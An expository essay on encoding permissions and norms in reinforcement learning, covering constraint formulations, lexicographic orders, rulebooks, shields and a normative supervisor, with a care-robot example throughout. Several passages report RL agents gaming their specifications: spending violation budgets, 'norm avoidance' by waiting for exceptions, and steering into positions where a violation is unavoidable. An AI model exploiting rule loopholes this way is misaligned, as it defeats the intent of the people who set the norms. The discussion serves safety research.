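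However, the limit applies to a whole policy. If the robot may make one unpermitted entry per ten shifts on average, that limit neither forbids nor allows any particular entry. If permission is a status that individual acts have, a limit on an average doesn't represent it.

### Four limits on the same robot

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a constraint. Three of them, together with a lexicographic order, show how much the choice of formulation matters. Suppose the care robot makes ten deliveries in a shift, nobody consents and there is no emergency. Without discounting, ten trips along the corridor give a total reward of 80 and ten short cuts give 100.

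The most common constraint limits the expected number of violations. If the robot may make at most 0.1 unpermitted entries per shift on average, the best policy uses the whole allowance. For example, it might take the short cut on the first delivery with probability 0.1 and otherwise keep to the corridor. This policy is worth 80.2. A constrained MDP may require a random choice like this, whereas an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions never does.

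A limit on the probability of *any* violation can allow more violations than the first limit. Suppose the chance that a shift contains at least one unpermitted entry must not exceed 10%. Once the robot has entered one bedroom, nine more entries in that shift don't count against the limit. The best policy is to enter on the first delivery with probability 0.1 and, if the robot does enter, to take the short cut on the other nine as well. This policy is worth 82 and averages one unpermitted entry per shift, ten times as many as under the first limit.

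The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. As Wachi and colleagues explain, a limit on the expected number can therefore replace an equal limit on the probability, though it is stricter. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made this substitution when training a humanoid robot and a drone, because learning tended to stall when they limited the probability directly.

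A limit can also apply at every step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h$$

With ξ = 0, the robot always takes the corridor. The constraint now applies to each act separately, so an entry without consent or an emergency is ruled out whatever the robot does on other days. The "= 1" is essential to this. Wachi and colleagues also list a version that limits only the *expected* cost at each step, and with a limit of 0.1 the robot could satisfy that version by entering at random on one delivery in ten.

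A lexicographic order minimises expected violations first and uses task reward only to break ties, so it has no threshold. In this example, it also keeps the robot in the corridor. It differs from the every-step limit when every option breaches some norm, as in the fire exit dilemma.

| Limit | Best policy when nobody consents | Value of a shift | If a breach is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 expected entries per shift | One entry in ten shifts, on average | 80.2 | No solution if more than 0.1 breaches are expected |
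| At most a 10% chance of any entry in a shift | Ten entries in one shift out of ten, on average | 82 | No solution if the chance exceeds 10% |
| No entry at any step | No entries | 80 | No solution |
| Lexicographic order | No entries | 80 | The option with the fewest expected breaches |

The number of violations cannot be negative, so if the expected number is zero, the probability of a violation is zero at every step. The first three limits therefore differ only when the designer allows some violations.

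### A lexicographic order with some tolerance

Under a strict lexicographic order, the smallest difference in expected violations outweighs any amount of task reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* illustrates this with three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 10 |
| *b* | 1 | 20 |
| *c* | 0.2 | 15 |

A strict order selects *a*. The thesis proposes "δ-lexicographic" selection, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest available, then picks the one with the highest reward. With δ = 0.3, it keeps *a* and *c*, and the agent takes *c*. The tolerance also protects against noise, since learned estimates are rarely exact and a strict order would discard an action whose estimated violations were only a thousandth higher.

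The thesis tests both methods on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road, with exceptions that depend on the circumstances. After two million training steps on the basic map, the taxi learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. In a variant that did not penalise waiting before it had a passenger, the taxi earned the maximum of 140.5, again without a violation, by waiting until evening, when an exception for late taxis allowed it to speed. The thesis calls such behaviour norm avoidance.

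The last map had a short cut across a piece of pavement. The strict agent did not take it, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 did, earning more reward but committing one violation.

The agent applies that tolerance to each decision separately, not to the total number of violations. At each bedroom door, the care robot's short cut involves exactly one more violation than the corridor, so with δ = 1 the short cut would pass the first stage every time. The robot would then take it on all ten deliveries. With δ = 0.3, the robot would never choose a certain violation, but it could repeatedly accept a 30% risk of one.

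### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have to follow many more norms than one rule about bedrooms. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving car company nuTonomy proposed ranking these norms in a "rulebook", which is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives every possible course of events a number, which is 0 if the rule is kept and higher for worse breaches. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better. When the priorities put all the rules in a single line, this ranking is a lexicographic order.

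Suppose a car has no time to stop for an obstacle and must either hit it or swerve across a double solid line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car swerves. If swerving would mean hitting an oncoming vehicle, a rulebook can rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

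Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an infeasible outcome. They argue that sometimes every outcome is terrible and the car must still choose the least bad one. Each rule therefore measures how badly the car breaks it. If a speed limit rule scored 1 for any speeding, a car that had to break it would not improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues instead score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. The rule against harming people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

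A rulebook can produce the right behaviour without recording permission correctly. A designer could rank "deliver urgently needed medicine" above "stay out of bedrooms", and the care robot would enter in an emergency even though nobody had written an exception. But the robot's log would show a breach of the lower-ranked rule, even though the regulation lets staff enter in an emergency. For the log to record the entry as permitted, the designer has to write the emergency exception into the bedroom rule.

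Later work places rulebooks between weighted penalties and strict orders. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), adding up weighted penalties corresponds to giving all the rules equal rank, while a lexicographic order ranks every rule above or below every other. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other, such as those protecting property and animals. Someone still has to choose the priorities, and Censi and colleagues hoped it would be national regulators, after public debate. But *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests built on rulebooks, notes that different driving situations call for different orders and offers its own only as a baseline.

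Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, adds a threshold to each rule. If $q_i(\pi)$ is the risk of breaking rule *i* under policy π and $\gamma_i$ is the acceptable level, policies are compared by their excess risk:

$$e_i(\pi) = \max\{q_i(\pi) - \gamma_i,\ 0\}$$

All policies below the threshold tie, and lower-priority rules decide between them. A car merging onto a motorway first reduces its collision risk to the acceptable level, then considers headway and comfort, and does not sacrifice either to reduce the risk further. If no policy reaches the threshold, the car chooses the one that comes closest. This seems the best of the lexicographic designs because the threshold, unlike δ, does not depend on the best option available, and because the car can still choose a policy when none complies, which an ordinary constraint would not allow.

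### Improving a policy without leaving the rules

Makarova and Abbas write the norm as a logical formula with a probability attached. Their language, probabilistic computation tree logic, can express conditions such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robot does not intrude until it has delivered the medicine":

$$P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg\textit{intrude}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{delivered})$$

Here *intrude* means entering a bedroom with neither consent nor an emergency. The reward still specifies the task, and the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the formula.

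Their algorithm adapts a standard method called policy improvement, which starts with any policy and changes one action at a time for the better. The new version starts with a policy that satisfies the formula, and then works through the states as follows:

1. It calculates the probability of satisfying the formula from each state under the current policy.
2. For each action available in the state, it calculates what that probability would be if the robot took the action now and followed the current policy afterwards.
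3. It discards actions for which the probability is below the threshold.
4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected return, if that beats the current one.

The algorithm stops when it goes through all the states without changing anything. When the robot is at the bedroom door without consent, the short cut is certain to violate the formula, so step 3 removes it. With consent, both routes pass and step 4 picks the short cut. If a narrow passage carried a 5% risk of the robot accidentally rolling into the bedroom, it would fail a threshold of 0.99 but pass one of 0.9.

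In step 3, the algorithm allows every action in a state from which the formula can no longer hold. A robot that has already broken the rule by being in the bedroom without permission is therefore free to stay there, unless the designer adds another norm requiring it to leave.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm ends with a compliant policy that no single permitted change of action would improve. This is only a local optimum, because a better policy may require two changes that don't help separately. In their experiment on a four-state model, where the agent had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4, the algorithm raised the expected return from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it stopped at 26.03, while the best compliant policy had an expected return of 78.71.

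Choosing some permitted actions at random can free the algorithm from such traps. On a harder task in the six-state model, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard with probability at least 0.85, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting. Given unlimited time, random choices would lead it to that policy, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little better than trying every policy.

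The robot falls short on the task rather than on compliance, which is preferable in a care robot because a slow delivery does less harm than an intrusion. Scale is a bigger problem. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* objects that the method has to store which states each action can lead to, which is unrealistic in a large environment, and that it cannot resolve conflicts between norms.

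In the deontic logic that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally, so every obligation implies a second, hidden reward that the agent maximises. They suspect that no reward given out step by step could replace the formula that states the obligation, as others have proved for a related logic. If they are right, a designer who wanted to use a reward instead would have to score whole courses of events, and would need a rule for deciding which ones score best. That rule would itself be a logical statement of the norm, like the formula it was meant to replace.

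### No exchange rate, and a number to inspect

The designer of a constraint doesn't have to decide how many points an intrusion is worth. A limit of zero intrusions needs no adjustment when the robot gets a faster motor. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that if the task reward has no upper bound, no finite penalty is sure to outweigh it.

Mestres and colleagues tested this advantage in practice. They trained a simulated humanoid to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres. A penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well as their constrained method, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance. With the drone, raising the penalties for unsafe flight made training unstable, though they say more careful tuning might have helped. These results suggest that penalties are hard to set, but don't show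 that they can't work. Many constrained methods also use a weight, called a multiplier, which they search for during training, so there is still an exchange rate even though nobody has to choose it.

The difficulty grows with the number of norms. Roy, Girgis and colleagues point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* that each new requirement adds another term to the reward. They propose a cost of 1 for each step that breaks a requirement and 0 for any other, so that a threshold sets how often the requirement may be broken.

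Constraints are easier to audit than penalties. An inspector can judge whether one intrusion per thousand deliveries is acceptable, but can learn little from a penalty of 57.5. A probability threshold may look arbitrary too, but Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and a wider argument about what is safe enough.

For example, *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists all 25 of its driving rules with their priorities and thresholds, such as a lateral acceleration limit of 3 metres per second squared. The list gives readers details they could not have found in a single reward, including that the rules on turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that the car can never violate, and that two other rules measure how closely the car follows a recorded human drive.

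### Does a budget license violations?

A limit above zero seems to permit what the norm forbids. A rule that the robot must not enter without consent is different from a rule that allows one such entry in ten shifts. The resident whose room the robot crosses gains nothing from the nine shifts in which it stayed out. An average also doesn't show how violations are distributed among residents. If one bedroom offers a better short cut than the rest, the best policy will use every permitted entry on that bedroom.

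Defenders can reply that no machine is perfect and that the allowance covers accidents, just as a hospital can set a target for infections without licensing them. But a hospital doesn't try to use up its target, whereas an optimiser uses any slack that earns reward, so an allowance meant for sensor errors also permits deliberate short cuts. A designer could reduce the problem by counting the two separately, with a limit of zero on deliberate entries and a small allowance for accidental ones.

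Randomised policies make matters worse because, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns, it is hard to explain decisions made at random or hold anyone accountable for them. The designer can insist on a policy that never randomises, but even finding out whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

The stronger reply is to use a limit that holds at every step and allows no violations. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually lower the task reward, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes every-step limits as much harder to learn under, because the robot must comply at each moment whatever random events occur. In practice, according to the survey, engineers often enforce these limits with a separate filter outside the learning process. In theory,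 they can also encode them by sending the agent to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. The first method handles permission outside the optimisation, and the second goes back to weighing violations against reward.

Keeping the limit inside the optimisation can still help the robot avoid places it can't leave without breaking a rule. A filter that checks only the next action may let the robot enter a passage whose only other exit is through a forbidden bedroom, because entering the passage breaks no rule. If the door behind it then locks, the robot can only leave through the bedroom. With a constraint on the whole policy, the optimiser accounts for that risk before the robot sets off.

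## The case for settling permission before optimisation

A designer can also take the bedroom rule out of the optimisation altogether. A separate process works out which actions the norms leave open in the robot's present state, and the robot picks the best of those:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in P(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return the robot expects if it takes action $a$ there. Without consent or an emergency, $P(s)$ contains only the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor whether the expected return from the short cut is 10 or 10,000. The designer doesn't have to tune a penalty for violations, and no number of violations is allowed.

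### Limits that are not goals

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's rights are "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal and are not themselves goals to promote. Course notes from Pomona College give the example of a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. If rights were goals, he would have to minimise innocent deaths and therefore kill, but as side constraints they forbid the killing. He may still save the others by any means that violates nobody's rights, but he faces no conflict of duties because he has no duty to save them by every possible means. Nozick thought this was closer to how people actually regard rights. According to the notes, his point was that we do not decide whether to respect someone's rights by calculating the effects.

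A side constraint forbids an action even when that action would reduce the total number of violations of the same kind. It forbids an uninvited entry today even if that entry would prevent two tomorrow. The formula above does the same, because it checks each action separately.

In an earlier essay, *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, Nozick allowed that it may always be possible to contrive a function whose maximisation matches a person's moral views. But his claim was about the structure of those views, which such a function would leave out.

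An opponent can accept that rights limit trade-offs against other benefits and still dispute how strict that limit is. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides between saying that rights resist such trade-offs "to some extent" and saying that they do so "entirely". If a resident were choking, few people would want the robot to wait outside the bedroom for consent. A defender can reply that the bedroom rule already has an exception for emergencies, and that a rule can be absolute once all its exceptions are written into it. But the people who write those exceptions must still weigh privacy against safety.

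The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1993) makes the opposite objection, that people who talk of side constraints still treat morality as a matter of bringing something about, with restrictions on how to do it. That may be a fair complaint about a theory of how people should treat one another, but a delivery robot's job is to bring something about.

In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) proposed that moral and ethical constraints should set the boundaries within which a robot maximises utility. However, his design does not fully separate these constraints from reward. When a robot has not yet learned how to act on a moral reaction, such as recognising that someone is being harmed, the design uses the strength of that reaction as a reward signal.

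### Reasons that do not count

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described another way for a norm to come before the weighing. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he called a reason for not acting on certain other reasons an "exclusionary reason". Ordinary reasons are weighed against each other, but an exclusionary reason removes some considerations from the weighing, however strong they are. On this account, once a resident refuses entry, the 2 points that the robot would gain from the short cut no longer count in favour of entering, so the refusal doesn't have to outweigh them. The refusal might exclude some considerations, such as the robot's convenience, and leave others, such as a fire, to be weighed.

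Deleting the short cut from $P(s)$ removes it as an option, which is what a side constraint does. It does not always remove the short cut's value as a consideration, which is what an exclusionary reason would do. The value of a route that the robot cannot choose should have no influence on its choice, but one of the experiments below shows that in practice it can.

### Why a reward is not a permission

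Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that deontic terms such as "right" and "forbidden" cannot describe a reward signal, because rewards, unlike permission, come in degrees.

Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish overall categories from contributory ones. Suppose you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. The promise is a contributory reason to go to dinner, and it remains one even though the child matters more, which is why you may feel you owe your friend an apology. But going to dinner is impermissible, which is an overall verdict on the situation. A reward seems more like a contribution to such a verdict than the verdict itself. Even so, Knoks and Slavkovik find it a strange contribution, because a single number can represent only one kind of reason, while promises and harms are reasons of different kinds.

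This partly supports settling permission separately. Knoks and Slavkovik still allow actions and policies to count as right by reference to the optimal policy, and they suggest giving morality a separate reward function from the agent's other goals. Permission's lack of degrees does not settle the matter either, because a designer can write a function that returns only 0 or 1, as the penalty for an unpermitted entry does. The yes-or-no answer becomes a matter of degree when the designer adds that number to the value of the delivery.

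Two of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples show why it helps to separate moral permission from optimisation. In one, a Pac-Man agent learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts, but the rewards it inferred mixed moral penalties with points for playing well. They object that this leaves no boundary between morality and rationality. In the other, an agent ranks several values, including its own achievement, and maximises them in order. If achievement comes last, they say, the agent picks the most rational of the moral policies. If it comes any higher, the agent will sometimes choose what is rational over what is moral. They also criticise the fixed ranking, because a promise might matter less than another consideration today but more tomorrow.

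### Sarma's argument that optimisers cannot follow norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes a much stronger claim, that systems based on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all. The targets are language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a single score, and training adjusts the first model to score higher. The argument runs as follows:

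1. A system governed by norms must hold some boundaries as categorical, so that no gain elsewhere can buy a breach. Sarma calls this *incommensurability*.
2. The system must also be able to suspend what it is doing when such a boundary is under threat. The detection of the threat must trigger the suspension, with no comparison of expected rewards, and the suspension must interrupt the process instead of adjusting its settings. Sarma calls this *apophatic responsiveness*.
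3. Incommensurability and apophatic responsiveness are each necessary for agency, and together they are sufficient. A system that lacks either is an instrument.
4. In a "constitutive" optimiser, the maximisation of an objective determines every change of state and every output.
5. Such a system puts all values on one scale, so it lacks incommensurability. If accuracy adds 100 to the reward, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.
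6. The system always produces the output with the highest score, so it lacks apophatic responsiveness. To such a system, a breach is just an option with a low score.
7. Language models trained by RLHF are constitutive optimisers.
8. Therefore they are instruments that norms cannot govern, however large they become.

Sarma supports the second premise with a regress argument. Suppose a system checks itself by reasoning about whether its processing has gone wrong. The check relies on the same processing that may be faulty, so it needs a further check, and so on. Only an alarm that works without inference can end the regress. Sarma compares this alarm to the pain that makes you pull your hand off a hot stove, and to the watchdog timer that resets a computer when its software hangs.

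The seventh premise is open to doubt. Training maximises a score, but the trained model does not necessarily do so whenever it runs. Sarma defends human agency by arguing that evolution selected for fitness but produced minds that work by their own logic and do not always pursue fitness. The same might be true of a trained network, and Sarma would need a reason to treat the two cases differently.

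The argument is about language models and needs adapting for robots. The fourth premise fits a simple robot better than it fits a language model, because a policy learned by Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value at every step. But a robot usually has components besides its policy. If one of them decides what belongs in $P(s)$, maximisation no longer determines everything the robot does, and the fourth premise is false of the robot as a whole.

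Choosing the best action from a restricted set is still optimisation, but it avoids the flaw that the fifth premise describes. The bedroom rule never enters the sum, so no number of points for speed can make the robot enter the bedroom. Sarma replies that such a filter is "external management, not internal governance", and that needing one confirms that the optimiser cannot govern itself. Sarma may be right about the optimiser, but in making this reply concedes that the complete system can keep a categorical boundary.

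Sarma leaves open whether a component that does not optimise could ever make a system an agent, and calls this a question about specific designs. A program that derives prohibitions with a theorem prover would meet part of the standard, since it is triggered by a prohibition rather than a comparison of rewards. But it works by inference, which the regress argument rules out. By Sarma's standard, the care robot would probably remain a well-managed instrument. A resident who wants privacy can be content with that, since she needs the robot to stay out of her room whether or not it is an agent.

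Sarma also rejects lexicographic orders, arguing that once an agent stops improving its first priority and turns to its second, the first can be traded for the second. This is hard to accept in the care robot's case, because once the expected number of unpermitted entries is zero, the robot cannot reduce it further, and under a strict order no saving of time can justify raising it again.

Sarma's distinction between rules and norms raises a more serious worry. A filter applies a finite list of rules, so it can miss situations that nobody foresaw but a norm would cover. For example, no list will capture everything covered by Minnesota's exception for cases where seeking consent is "clearly inadvisable". Penalties and constraints have the same difficulty, because their designer must also say in advance what counts as a breach.

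### Shields and the normative supervisor

Engineers have built several components that remove actions before the robot chooses. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describe one called a shield. The designer specifies safe behaviour in temporal logic, and a program uses this specification to build the shield before the agent starts work. The shield then keeps the agent out of unsafe states. It could keep a robot out of a passage where it might get trapped, if the specification counts the passage as unsafe.

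Neufeld and colleagues built their own alternative, the normative supervisor, to check norms while the agent is running, so that its operators can change them without retraining. They tested it on Pac-Man with the "vegan" norm, which matters only while the ghosts are "scared" after Pac-Man has eaten a power pellet. At each step, the supervisor does the following:

1. It turns the state of the game into a list of facts, such as where the ghosts are and whether they are scared.
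2. It adds definitions that connect the norm to Pac-Man's moves. If a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it.
3. A theorem prover works out which moves are obligatory and which are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and Pac-Man's learned policy chooses among the rest.
5. If no move complies, the supervisor scores each one by how many norms apply to it less how many it defeats, passes on the moves with the best score, and records the violation.

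Under the vegan norm, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average. For each result below, an agent that had learned to eat scared ghosts for points played 1,000 games. "Vegetarian" norms forbid eating blue ghosts but no others.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
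| Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Vegan, and never enter a power pellet's cell | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegan, and never enter the area around a power pellet | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten from 1.74 per game to 0.043, or about one every 23 games, and Pac-Man won almost as often as before. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man always has a compliant move unless scared ghosts block both ways out of a corner or tunnel, or a scared ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end.

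The vegetarian agent ate no blue ghosts but used its permission to eat orange ones, eating nearly as many as an agent with no norms. In an earlier trial of 100 games, with less training, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost. The two had moved into a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost became scared, and Pac-Man ate it. The move had complied with every norm when the supervisor checked it.

In the 2026 tests of restraining bolts, agents that learned the vegan norm through penalties ate fewer ghosts, at most 0.009 per game. This is not a fair comparison, because the maps, algorithms and amounts of training differed. Still, a gap in that direction would not be surprising, since an agent that expects penalties can learn to avoid places where ghosts might trap it, whereas the supervisor steps in only when a ghost is one move away.

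### What happens when the policy has not learned the norms

The worst results in the table come from norms meant to prevent trouble. Pac-Man can win without eating a power pellet, but when the supervisor kept it out of the cells containing them, it won only 13.9% of games. (A stricter ban made winning impossible because it put some of the food out of reach.) The milder ban lowered the win rate because it created four more places where ghosts could trap Pac-Man, and because the policy had been trained without the norm. The policy kept recommending the move into the forbidden cell, the supervisor kept removing that move, and the next best option was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then waited, in some cases until a ghost caught it.

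The care robot could get stuck in the same way. Suppose it is at the bedroom door, where the short cut is worth 10, the corridor is worth 8, and the robot can also wait for one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, training without the bedroom rule gives waiting a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the robot can take the short cut at the next step. If the supervisor then removes the short cut, the robot chooses waiting, at 9, over the corridor, at 8. It makes the same choice at every later step, because the value of waiting is still based on the short cut it can no longer take.

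The designer can cure this by settling permission before training as well as before each choice. The robot then learns the value of each action on the assumption that it will choose only permitted actions later:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a' \in P(s')} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where *s′* is the next state. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the robot sets off down the corridor.

Exceptions caused a related problem. Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had broken the vegan norm in that game. In 1,000 games, it broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Under the plain vegan norm, it ate 43 ghosts, each a violation. When they allowed it to eat only more ghosts of the same colour, it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. The researchers think the extra points from permitted ghosts taught the policy to get into positions where eating one was unavoidable.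 They suggest withholding rewards that result from violations, which would mean changing the reward after all.

### Learning what is permitted, then learning the task

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, settle permission before training. Their agent first watches others perform a task while obeying the norms. If it has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them as permitted, and it treats any action it has never seen in that state as forbidden. It then learns the task by ordinary Q-learning among the actions that are not forbidden.

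The test took place in a simulated supermarket with norms against actions such as shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. In the first task, the agent had to find the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had a single obligatory action in 278 (80%) of the 349 accessible positions that were not already next to the baskets. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. It also broke no norms, even while learning. An ordinary learner practising a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 violations per attempt early in training.

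The demonstrations, however, came from a Q-learning agent that had lost 50 points for each norm violation. Scheutz and Little therefore did not show that a designer can do without penalties, because their agent extracted its permissions from behaviour that penalties had produced. Much of the speed also came from copying a demonstrator that had already learned the task. The experiment does show that, once the permitted actions are known, an agent can learn a task without breaking norms in the process, which matters for a robot that has to learn among people.

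The guarantee also depends on a simulation in which every action has its intended result. If a real robot ended up in a state that no demonstrator had visited, every action there would count as forbidden, so it would have no permitted way out.

The agent's notion of obligation is also too broad, as Scheutz and Little acknowledge, because an action that everyone takes may be the best one without being obligatory. If every nurse who trained the care robot used the corridor, the robot would conclude that it must use the corridor, even when a resident consents to the short cut. More demonstrators would help, since the robot would learn that the corridor is optional with consent if even one nurse took the short cut in that situation.

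A second algorithm compares whole shopping trips and looks for changes they share. It inferred from two trips that a shopper must take a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Paying is a norm, but putting food in the basket is just part of shopping, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart.

### Acting only on a permission

A designer can instead write the permissions down. *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that may act only if they have permission. The designer gives the system a finite list of explicit permissions, called a permission base, and the system derives others by ranking situations according to the listed permissions they satisfy, rather than by reward. One situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every listed permission that the other satisfies. An act is implicitly permitted in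 given circumstances if it occurs in at least one of the best situations where those circumstances hold.

Ciabattoni and colleagues give the example of a robot at a junction where the light is red, green or flashing orange. The designer lists one permission to cross on green and another to cross on green or orange if no vehicle is coming from the right. They show that the robot can derive a permission to cross when the light is green, or when the light is not red and no vehicle is coming from the right. It cannot derive one when the light is red, or when its only information is that the light is orange.

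They also define a "tacit" permission, which exists whenever the system cannot derive a prohibition. This is close to von Wright's weak permission, and they warn that an agent should not act on it alone. In their logic, an act is prohibited only if the system can derive a permission *not* to do it and cannot derive a permission to do it. In the junction example, the designer's list contains no permission to stay put at a red light, so crossing on red is not prohibited. It is therefore tacitly permitted, and a robot that relied on tacit permission alone would drive through the light.

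The same definitions can turn a permission into an obligation. If the care robot's only listed permission is to enter the bedroom when the resident consents, then once she does, entering is permitted and staying out is not, so the robot is obliged to enter. That makes sense for a system that may do only what it has permission to do, since a single permitted option leaves it no choice. But it is still a mistake, like thinking that a driver must make a U-turn because a sign allows one. To avoid it, the designer has to list a permission to stay out as well.

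Ciabattoni and colleagues analysed the junction in logic but did not train a robot on it. They proved that checking what follows from a permission base is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. A robot with a long list may need its permissions worked out before its shift, which is difficult if residents can change their minds during the day.

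## What a reward function can and cannot express

The disagreement about where to put the bedroom rule is partly mathematical. Several proofs bear on it, and they seem to conflict until one asks what it means for a reward function to "represent" something. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to a language. They argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and that a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences between policies that it produces, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. On this view, a penalty of 3 for entering a bedroom does not by itself mean "forbidden". Whether the whole function represents a permission depends on whether it has to reproduce the one policy the designer wants, the set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of all policies.

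### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising one expected sum of rewards can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, where each lottery assigns probabilities to histories, and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can reproduce the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

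- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Absolute priorities break this axiom.
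- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, which is the discount for that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that a single number can measure the value of each history. The fifth lets that number build up step by step. If *u* is the value of a history, *t* a step and *h* the history that follows it, then

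$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ its discount factor, which may differ between steps.

An absolute priority breaks continuity. Let A be a quick delivery by a permitted route, B a slow delivery, and C an entry with neither consent nor an emergency. Continuity requires that some small enough chance of C be worth accepting to get A instead of B. If the ban on C is absolute, no chance is small enough. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider preferences in which any chance of a terrible outcome, however tiny, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They prove that if the other axioms hold, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, such a preference requires two numbers in lexicographic order. The first is the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome, and the second is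 the reward.

Whether a nursing home should want such a preference is debatable. A robot that treated every entry this way would abandon all its deliveries to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally rolling over a threshold. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that can never be traded off may be uncommon in practice. But a strict rule about permission need not apply to accidents. It can forbid the robot to *choose* the shortcut while the designer weighs the risk of skidding into a bedroom like any other risk.

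Constraints that allow some violations break independence as well as continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small artificial example, and the care robot is another. Suppose the robot may make at most half an unpermitted entry per delivery on average, and nobody consents. The corridor is then better than the short cut, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot's route depends on a coin flip. On tails it takes the corridor, and on heads it takes whichever route the designer has picked. Picking the short cut for heads gives an average value of 9 and an average of half an entry, which is within the limit, while picking the corridor gives a value of 8. The short cut is now the better pick, although nothing about the entry itself has changed. Whether an act is permitted should not depend on how a coin might have landed. A limit of zero avoids this reversal, because even a 50%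 chance of entering exceeds it.

### One desired policy

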